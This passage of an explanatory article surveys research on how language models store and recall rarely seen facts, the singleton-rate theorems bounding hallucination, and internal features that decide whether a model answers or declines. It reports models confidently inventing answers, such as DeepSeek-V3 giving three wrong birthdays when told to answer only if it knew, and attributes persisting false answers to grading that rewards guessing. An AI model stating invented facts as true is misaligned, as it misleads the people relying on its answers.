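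Real models are also trained on text about many other people, which may help. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help. A model trained on many varied obituaries may therefore store Varnham's date in a form it can recall. This would help explain why a single exposure in Chang and colleagues' experiment made a fact more probable in paraphrases too.

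In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used more natural text. They invented events and described each one in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Models learned to answer questions about the events better from these documents than from structured lists of the same facts, even though they had read the lists more times because the lists made up a smaller dataset. The researchers caution that some of the improvement may come from learning what the invented material is generally like, rather than from learning individual facts.

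### One direction

Recall also depends on the order in which a fact was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" usually can't answer questions that require "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the work, but was right 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked what the person was known for.

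Training the model on 30 paraphrases of each fact didn't help, but all of them kept the name and description in the same order. For facts that put the name first, the researchers also found that, given the description, the model rated the correct name no more probable than a random name from the same dataset.

The training method probably explains this. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. The sentence "Edith Varnham was born on 4 March 1931" therefore trains the model to predict the date from the name, but not the name from the date. The former student's blog post also puts her name first, so training on it wouldn't help the model answer "Which teacher was born on 4 March 1931?" But a model can easily answer the question if the sentence is in the prompt.

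Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. When given the names of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This test is less conclusive because the researchers couldn't check the order in which GPT-4's training data stated these facts. GPT-4 may also have been trained to decline some questions about private people, though base models without that training showed the same imbalance.

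Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because, under Zipf's law, many rare facts still appear in only one order. Some training methods produce models that can answer in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that such models store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model that reads a fact once in the usual way learns at most one of them.

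### Encoding and knowing in current models

Both experiments used invented facts and older models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact (an "empty shelf") or because it stored the fact but can't recall it (a "lost key").

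The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of the commercial models, so they defined encoding and knowledge by the models' behaviour. To test encoding, they gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either continue the sentence or answer a question placed after the passage. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the passage, two that followed the order of the original text and two that reversed it. For example, one question asked which bassist helped three former members of Friends Again form the band Love and Money, and another asked which band he formed with them.

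The model answered each item eight times, and it passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and knows it if it passes all four questions. The researchers repeated the questions with thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate text before answering. They then sorted the facts into five profiles:

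| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
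| Inference without encoding: known only with thinking, and not encoded | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they couldn't recall 26% to 34% of them (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least viewed fifth and found that the gap was mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the less popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the less popular ones. Thinking cut this 21-point gap to 12.5 points.

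Some of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding tests 96% of the time but answer all four questions correctly only 41% of the time, even though the questions are no harder than the encoding tests. The reversed questions also add to the difference. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original order for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but all four for only about 65%, so about half of its recall failures without thinking involved only the reversed questions.

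Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures became more common with size, mainly because the larger models had encoded more facts. The 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model about 47%.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any model. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li, because Wikipedia's facts usually also appear elsewhere in other words, and models are trained on many kinds of questions and answers.

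Reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions. Another possible explanation is that, when the band's name is among the options, the model can use the link it learned, from the band to the bassist.

### From Wikipedia to once-seen facts

These results don't show that models have encoded most once-seen facts. Other websites copy, translate and summarise Wikipedia, and developers often give it extra weight in training. A model may therefore have seen the facts on a rarely viewed page dozens of times. Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect proxy for how often a fact appears. They also chose Wikipedia partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts.

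The encoding test may also count facts as encoded when a model only guessed them. The passages average 116 words, and a strong model may be able to work out the answer from their details. The researchers excluded facts that looked easy to guess and didn't allow thinking in this test, but a model can guess without writing out its reasoning. By this test, Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers are rarely easy to guess from the passages, though a stronger model would guess better. Running the same test on pages written after a model's training data ended would show how often it guesses correctly.

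Models probably fail to encode most facts they see only once, because one exposure stores so little of each fact, and recall problems affect the few they do encode. The Wikipedia results apply better to facts mentioned perhaps tens or hundreds of times, which current models often store but can't reliably recall.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Researchers can look for stored facts more directly in open models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. Some scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities, including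 the probability that it would call an answer true. The other method used a probe, trained on other questions, to read the model's internal state.

The probe ranked answers better than any output-based method for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had not produced it in any sample.

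One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first. However, a probe can overestimate what a model has stored. This one could favour "Volvo Buses" because the question contains the word "Volvo", even if the model hasn't learned who makes the B58. The researchers chose types of question whose answers are hard to guess, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They didn't count how often the facts appeared in training, so the results can't show whether the hidden facts include any seen only once.

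Some of these failures happen at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The correct first token also narrows down the possible answers, so a model may complete the answer without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared how confidently models continued from correct first tokens and from equally probable wrong ones of the same type. The models were more confident after the correct tokens, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer, even when they would almost never have begun it correctly by themselves.

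### How thinking helps recall

Thinking can help a model answer a question such as when someone was born, even though there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. The first is apparently that the extra tokens let the model do more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens contain. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original, accuracy on one set of difficult questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results worse.

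Real thinking helped more than the repeated sentence because it often contains related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit. For Varnham, a model might first recall her school and home town, which would recreate some of the obituary's context and make the date easier to recall.

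Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking helps simply by making answers more varied, so that one of them is eventually right. They measured how consistently each model was right over eight attempts. Models trained to think were right more consistently when they did so, which greater variety can't explain. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer.

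*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a model's occasional correct answers until it gives them reliably. This can work only if the model sometimes gets the answer right to begin with.

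Thinking helps much less when the fact isn't stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered at most 20% of the facts that models trained to think hadn't encoded. It can also do harm, since Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were more often false when the thinking before them contained false facts. The risk is probably greatest when the model has few true facts to recall about a person, as with Varnham.

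## The link between once-seen facts and the rate of false answers

A model can't recall Edith Varnham's birth date if she never appeared in its training data, however well it stores and retrieves facts. How often a model gets such questions depends on how much its training data left out. Nobody can count the missing facts, but counting the facts that appear exactly once gives a good estimate of how often missing ones come up. Two theorems use this estimate to set a minimum rate of false answers for certain models.

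### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a small corpus contains ten statements of birth dates. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and Varnham and two other private people have one each. How likely is the next statement to be about someone new?

We can estimate the chance that an eleventh statement will be about a new person by removing each of the ten statements in turn and checking whether the person it describes appears in the other nine. Einstein does, but Varnham doesn't, so her statement is new relative to the others. Three of the ten statements, including hers, are new in this sense. If the statements are independent draws from one source, the eleventh should be new about 30% of the time.

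The fraction of training statements whose fact appears only once is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of facts that do not appear in the sample. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. For any distribution of facts, the estimate is within 3√(ln 400 / *N*) of the true missing mass with 99% probability, where *N* is the number of statements. This margin is 23 percentage points for 1,000 statements and 0.07 points for 100 million.

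The estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts seen once divided by the total number of statements rather than the number of distinct facts. In the earlier Zipf's law example, half of the 1,000 people appeared once, but the singleton rate was 7%.

### From missing facts to false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a well-calibrated model must make false statements at a rate close to the singleton rate. They consider a model that trains on documents containing at most one fact each, all of them true, and then writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning nobody could work them out from the rest of the data. One example is a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

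With 99% probability, any such model satisfies

rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. Calibration here applies to whole statements: among statements that the model produces with a given probability, the average real frequency should equal that probability. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements about as much total probability as the missing facts have in the source. But it can't tell the missing facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just like them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

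If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunch posts that a calibrated model generates will be false. But few academic references appear only once, because CVs, indexes and other papers repeat them. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that statistics alone don't force a model to invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Smith and colleagues found that a larger Llama model could recall less famous papers, which fits that explanation.

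The bound is useful only when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, ignoring leap years, so the third term is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82. This exceeds most singleton rates, and when it does, the bound gives no information at 99% confidence.

### The singleton-rate theorem

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays and allows for questions and abstention. The training data consist of *N* examples, each pairing a prompt with a response. Every prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of all the others. The response in the data is either that answer or "I don't know". For any learning algorithm, with at least 99% probability,

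err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model gives a false answer to a prompt drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. A response of "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer, but the example still counts towards *N*.
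- |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong answers to a prompt, and min|*E*| is the smallest such number for any prompt.
- *δ* measures miscalibration at one threshold, a probability of 1/min|*E*|. It is the difference between two shares: how often the model's own responses have a probability above the threshold, and how often true responses from the source do. Both use the probabilities that the model assigns.

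Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays and a fifth of them are singletons. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − *δ*, or about 0.18 − *δ*. A well-calibrated model would give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. The result depends heavily on the size of the corpus:

| Statements (*N*) | Third term | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | −2.22 − *δ* |
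| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − *δ* |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − *δ* |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 − *δ* |

The bound in the first row is negative, so it is uninformative, because an error rate can't be below zero. At this singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 statements. The third term is just an allowance for chance in the sample, so the lower bound for small datasets doesn't mean that models trained on them make fewer errors.

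Kalai and colleagues also proved that the bound is nearly the best possible. They described a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, or about 20.1% for the corpus of 100 million. The lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated learner can guarantee for that corpus is therefore between 18% and 20.1%.

These figures are shares of responses, and people who appear often in the data count for more. The paper's introduction says more loosely that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A reader could easily take that as a share of people, which would be seven times too high in the Zipf's law example.

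### How the proof works

The proof converts the problem of writing true answers into one of recognising them. It uses a test in which half the items are true responses and half are random wrong answers. The procedure labels an item valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1/364 for birthdays. It can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model gives false answers.

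If a wrong date is above the threshold, the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/364. If a true response is below the threshold, the argument uses calibration. Suppose 20% of true responses fall below it. In a calibrated model, 20% of the model's own responses must fall below it too. Few of these can be true, because each prompt has at most two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and each has a probability of at most 1/364. The rest must be false. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

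err ≥ 2 × (share of items mislabelled) − 2/min|*E*| − *δ*

If the training data never give a person's birthday, the trained model would be the same whatever that birthday was, so we can treat the birthday as chosen at random after training. On average, no labelling procedure can then do better than a coin toss on items about that person. The share of mislabelled items is therefore at least half the missing mass, minus a small allowance for chance, and the singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

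### The errors fall on facts the model never saw

The theorem's proof counts only mistakes on prompts that are never answered in the training data. It doesn't show that models must get once-seen facts wrong, although people often read it that way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a learner could classify all the other prompts perfectly by memorising them. The learner in their upper bound memorises every fact in the data, including those it saw once, and picks a random answer for every other prompt. Its error rate is still about equal to the singleton rate, because once-seen facts are used only to estimate how often unseen ones come up.

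Four imaginary models show the difference, assuming a missing mass of 20% and training data that always give a date:

| Once-seen birthdays | Response about people absent from the data | False answers | *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | A random date | 19.9% | 0 |
| Kept | One arbitrary date, with certainty | 19.9% | 0.2 |
| Kept | "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 |
| Forgotten | A random date for them and for once-seen people | More than 19.9% | 0 |

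The same method of removing one statement gives an estimate of how much forgetting adds to the rate of false answers. The chance that the next statement is about someone who has appeared exactly once is roughly the share of statements about people who appear exactly twice. In the Zipf's law example, 167 people appear twice, accounting for 334 of the 7,069 mentions, or 4.7%. A calibrated model that kept every fact would give false birthdays about 7% of the time, and one that forgot all the once-seen facts would do so about 12% of the time. Real models usually retain little from one exposure, so their error rates should be well above the theorem's minimum.

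Developers can't reduce false answers by deleting once-seen facts from the corpus. The singleton rate would fall to zero, but the model would be trained on fewer facts. The theorem would no longer apply, because the filtered corpus would not be a random sample.

### What the theorem assumes

Real corpora aren't random samples. Copied pages can stop a fact from being a singleton, and deduplication can make it one again, but neither changes the chance that new text mentions an unknown person. The singleton rate in a web corpus is therefore an uncertain estimate of the missing mass.

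The facts must also be arbitrary. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to make false statements about which of two numbers is larger. Many facts are partly predictable. Varnham's name and career make some birth years more likely than others, and a model that uses these clues can do better than the random guessing that the proof assumes. The bound also depends on the number of plausible wrong answers. With 20 plausible countries of birth, the second term is about 0.1, but for a yes-or-no question it is 2, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues give a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

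The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that the training data contains only true statements. Kalai and colleagues expect more false answers when either assumption fails. For example, a model can repeat errors from its data. They also expect more false answers if users' questions differ from the training prompts, but this difference could raise or lower the rate. If users mostly ask about famous people, they will ask about facts missing from the training data less often than the theorem assumes.

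Calibration, measured by *δ*, matters most. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should keep *δ* small by imagining that all the probabilities above the threshold are multiplied by a constant, then everything is rescaled to total 1. The size of *δ* equals the slope of the loss as that constant changes. If *δ* isn't zero, this adjustment would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. The argument concerns loss on the source as a whole, but training for many epochs mainly lowers the loss on text the model has already been trained on, and can make the model overconfident about that text.

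As evidence that *δ* is small, both papers reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is only indirect, because choosing among four options is much easier than assigning probabilities to every possible statement.

A model with low loss can still rarely make false statements if it isn't calibrated. Kalai and Vempala imagine changing any model so that it outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time. The changed model would make false statements less than 1% of the time, but its loss would rise by at most 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. The bound doesn't rule out such a model because it is badly miscalibrated.

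Models that abstain avoid the bound in the same way. The third model in the table never gives a false answer, and its *δ* of 0.2 cancels the singleton rate of 0.2. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that false answers are not inevitable in general. A system could avoid them by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and answering "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. They attribute the false answers that persist after later training largely to grading that rewards guessing.

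### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appear. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and repeated them different numbers of times. They drew the counts from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution and adjusted its shape to set the singleton rate.

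The researchers then trained bigram models, which choose each entry using only the one before it. Such a model can join parts of different records, for example by giving a film the release year of another film in the same genre. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share could rise more slowly than the singleton rate without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose.

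Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, all much smaller and older than current systems, on invented biographies. Each training set had 10,000 examples, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and confabulated less.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't isolate the cause it describes. When the dataset size is fixed, a lower singleton rate also means the model reads each biography more often and so learns it better. The researchers counted a wrong employer as false whether or not the person was in the training data. The improvement may therefore come from the model remembering seen facts better rather than from having fewer unseen ones.

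Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce false statements by deliberately making the models less calibrated. They did this by repeating a small share of the training examples, a method called upweighting. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. False statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slightly.

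The 40% reduction may not apply to current chatbots, most of which are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased false statements. Doing both had no effect in any of the four models.

Upweighting makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often when it writes freely. It makes fewer false statements partly because it writes about a narrower set of people, which doesn't help a user who asks about Varnham. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias and suggest that repeating only once-seen facts might work better, because a model is least confident about these. That might help the model remember them, but it wouldn't add any of the missing facts that the theorem is about.

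Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the 2024 bound that developers could calculate without knowing the true distribution of facts. It measures miscalibration by comparing the model's probabilities with the training sample. This version can't be right as stated, because a model that only repeats its training statements matches the sample perfectly. The formula would predict that this model makes false statements at about the singleton rate, but it makes none. Comparing the model's probabilities with a fresh sample would avoid the problem.

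### Giving up calibration

Abandoning calibration doesn't by itself prevent false statements. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. As in Kalai and Vempala's setting, all the training statements are true, so a model that makes false statements must be innovating. The paper also proves that a model that innovates will almost always make false statements.

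Suppose the source contains at most *K* facts, and |*U*| plausible statements are missing from the training data. If all the missing statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with a probability of at most *K*/|*U*|. A model that innovates at all will therefore make some false statements with a probability of at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. The rate follows from similar reasoning. For a chosen failure probability *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *ε*,

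rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × [1 − *K*/(*ε*|*U*|)]

If there is one fact for every million unseen statements and *ε* = 1%, at least 99.99% of the new statements the model produces are false. The formula does not include calibration or the size of the corpus. In this setting, a model can eliminate false statements only by producing nothing new.

Most of this result comes from assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real models often write new sentences that are true, because they can paraphrase, calculate and draw conclusions. Das and Srivastava tested a case that breaks the assumption, using simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Outputs were labelled by hand and by four language models according to whether they could be reviews, and the share that failed closely tracked the share that was new. But the labels measure whether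 the text makes sense as a review, not whether it is true, so the test can't show that the share of new outputs predicts factual errors.

### More once-seen examples, more discoveries

Existing data make some untested scientific ideas more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore replaced the assumption that every unseen statement is equally unlikely to be true, under which a model could discover something new only by luck. They call the plausible candidates the frontier and assume that each has a probability between *a* and *b* of being true.

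A model that proposes candidates from the frontier will make both discoveries and errors. If half the candidates are true, it can expect one discovery for each false proposal, and if a tenth are true, one for every nine. The singleton rate limits how much probability a calibrated model gives to unseen statements of either kind. Leaving out small terms, the bounds are

*a* × (1 − *ρ*) × (sr − miscalibration) ≤ expected rate of discovery ≤ *b* × (sr + miscalibration)

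where *ρ* is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For example, if sr = 0.2, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.5 and the model is calibrated, discoveries make up between 1% and 10% of its output.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the models had to name a compound from its elements, properties and a description of its structure. The test compounds entered the database after the training data were collected. In the other, they had to find a single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. Within each stage of training, the datasets for a task were all the same size, with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, and the models saw each dataset once.

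Both models made more correct discoveries on both tasks as the singleton rate rose. With 16 attempts per compound, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new compounds at a singleton rate of 0% and 27.8% at a rate of 100%. On unseen compounds from the same period as the training data, its false proposals increased along with its discoveries, as the theory predicts. When the researchers ran the second stage of training for three or five epochs, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, but discoveries no longer did.

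In the first task of these experiments, a singleton is a set of elements with only one compound in the training data. Hydrogen and oxygen, for instance, would not be a singleton if the data included both water and hydrogen peroxide. In the second task, a singleton is a DNA sequence with no close relative in the data. The researchers therefore varied how isolated the training examples were, rather than how often a model read the same fact, such as Varnham's birthday. They also chose examples to reach each singleton rate, so the rate does not estimate the missing mass as it would in a random sample.

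More varied training data could also explain the gains. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built datasets that each had 10,000 compounds covering 5,000 sets of elements, with singleton rates from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still rose with the rate. But because the number of sets was fixed, raising the rate also made the sets that weren't singletons larger. At 0%, every set had two compounds, while at 40%, a thousand sets had six each. The models may have learned more from these larger sets than from the singletons.

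## What a model says when it lacks the fact

The singleton-rate theorem applies only to base models. Chatbots receive further training, which teaches them to answer questions in conversation and sometimes to decline. If a user asks when Edith Varnham was born and the chatbot can't supply the date, it may say so or make one up.

### From a name to a made-up date

An unusual name such as "Edith Varnham" takes several tokens. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, attention heads in the early layers gather these tokens at the last position of the name. Heads in later layers read stored facts from that position and pass them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this route, which earlier researchers had found in other models.

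If the weights store nothing about Varnham, the later heads have no useful information to pass on. The rest of the question still affects the prediction, since "born" makes a date likely and "Edith" makes some decades likelier than others. Suppose the model gives 1928 a probability of 4%, gives the true year, 1931, 2.2%, and spreads the rest over 50 other years. No year stands out, but the probabilities add up to 1, so the model will produce one of them. That year becomes part of the text, and the model adds a day and a month in the same way.

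A chatbot can be likely to state a date even when it gives every possible year a low probability. When a chatbot declines to answer, it usually does so in its first few words, before it gets to the year. Suppose it gives openings such as "I don't have" a total probability of 30%, and openings such as "Edith Varnham was born" 70%. It will then state a date 70% of the time, even if no single year has a probability above 4%.

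Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signals inside a model that indicate whether it can recall facts about a named entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state down into a small number of active features, and compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities.

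Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities, or almost exclusively on unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four kinds of entity and were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. One "unknown" feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers sorted entities only by the model's answers, so "unknown" covers both facts the model never saw and facts it failed to keep or recall.

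To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they amplified the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could activate the feature, it declined much less often. Amplifying a "known" feature made it decline slightly less often and caused it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The amplification was about twice as strong as the model's normal internal signal, so the weight-editing test is better evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

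Amplifying the "unknown" feature also made later heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. A model that doesn't recognise a name may therefore have trouble retrieving a fact it has stored about that person.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises it, the model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features suppress that response. The Anthropic researchers suggest that confabulations often occur when these features suppress it by mistake.

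Models may be especially prone to this mistake with rare names. Varnham's obituary names her four times but gives her birth date once, so a model could learn to recognize her name without learning the date well enough to recall it. Recognizing the name would then stop the model from declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall the date. This is an inference that Ferrando and colleagues didn't test. They didn't count how often the training data mentioned each entity, and they discarded the partly known entities, for which the problem should be worst.

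Gemma also tended to answer yes when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even an unknown one. In an older Gemma chat model, they found an internal feature associated with text about undisclosed or uncertain information. The feature's activation before the answer began could be used to distinguish a question the model would get right from one it would get wrong about 73% of the time, although the model answered both.

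### How common facts displace rare ones

A model that can't supply a rare fact may give a related one that is better known. Gemma probably did this when it answered that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus. Sources can also give different versions of the same fact, and a model may give the better-known version. For example, the film site IMDb gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, while a poetry site gives 27 August.

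Suppose a corpus states 99 times that the date is 26 August and once that it is 27 August. A model that matched these proportions would give 27 August a probability of 1%. Greedy decoding would never produce it, and sampling would produce it about once in a hundred answers. Each training step on "26" also lowers the score of "27", because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of any token other than the target equals that token's probability, which is always positive.

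Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a benchmark from such disagreements. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter would reject, and had a language model find pairs of pages that disagreed about the same fact. Another model wrote questions about the disagreements. The researchers kept a question only if independent sources, such as Wikipedia, supported each version and human reviewers approved it. This left 1,094 questions, which they put to 32 models without any documents or search:

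| Model | Gave both versions | Gave one | Gave neither, or added a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models failed much less often, but much of the improvement came from answers that gave only one version. Reasoning before answering raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen models. In some cases, the reasoning led a model to treat one version as the consensus. For 206 questions, no model gave both versions.

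Pan and colleagues then counted the documents in their corpus that supported each version. When more documents supported the common version, the models failed outright less often but gave more one-sided answers. Each one-standard-deviation increase in documents supporting the rarer version was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. These are associations, and the counts come from a public corpus rather than the models' own training data.

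The benchmark measures displacement better than it measures memory for facts seen only once. It required independent support for each version of a fact, and the best models almost always gave at least one version, so most of these facts probably appear many times in training data. Leaving out a version also isn't always a mistake. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, so sources that give this rarer date as her birthday probably confuse her birth with her baptism.

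### Questions about things that don't exist

Questions about nonexistent things can test cleanly how a model responds to a fact it never saw, because any specific answer must be invented. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names of such things by recombining parts of real names. For technical terms, they replaced about half the words with words from other terms or with blends, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they joined common phrases to rarer ones, producing names such as "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared, in any of four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

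The researchers asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted every response that didn't abstain as a fabrication, using another model as the judge. The rates below are for a sample of the invented events, places and works:

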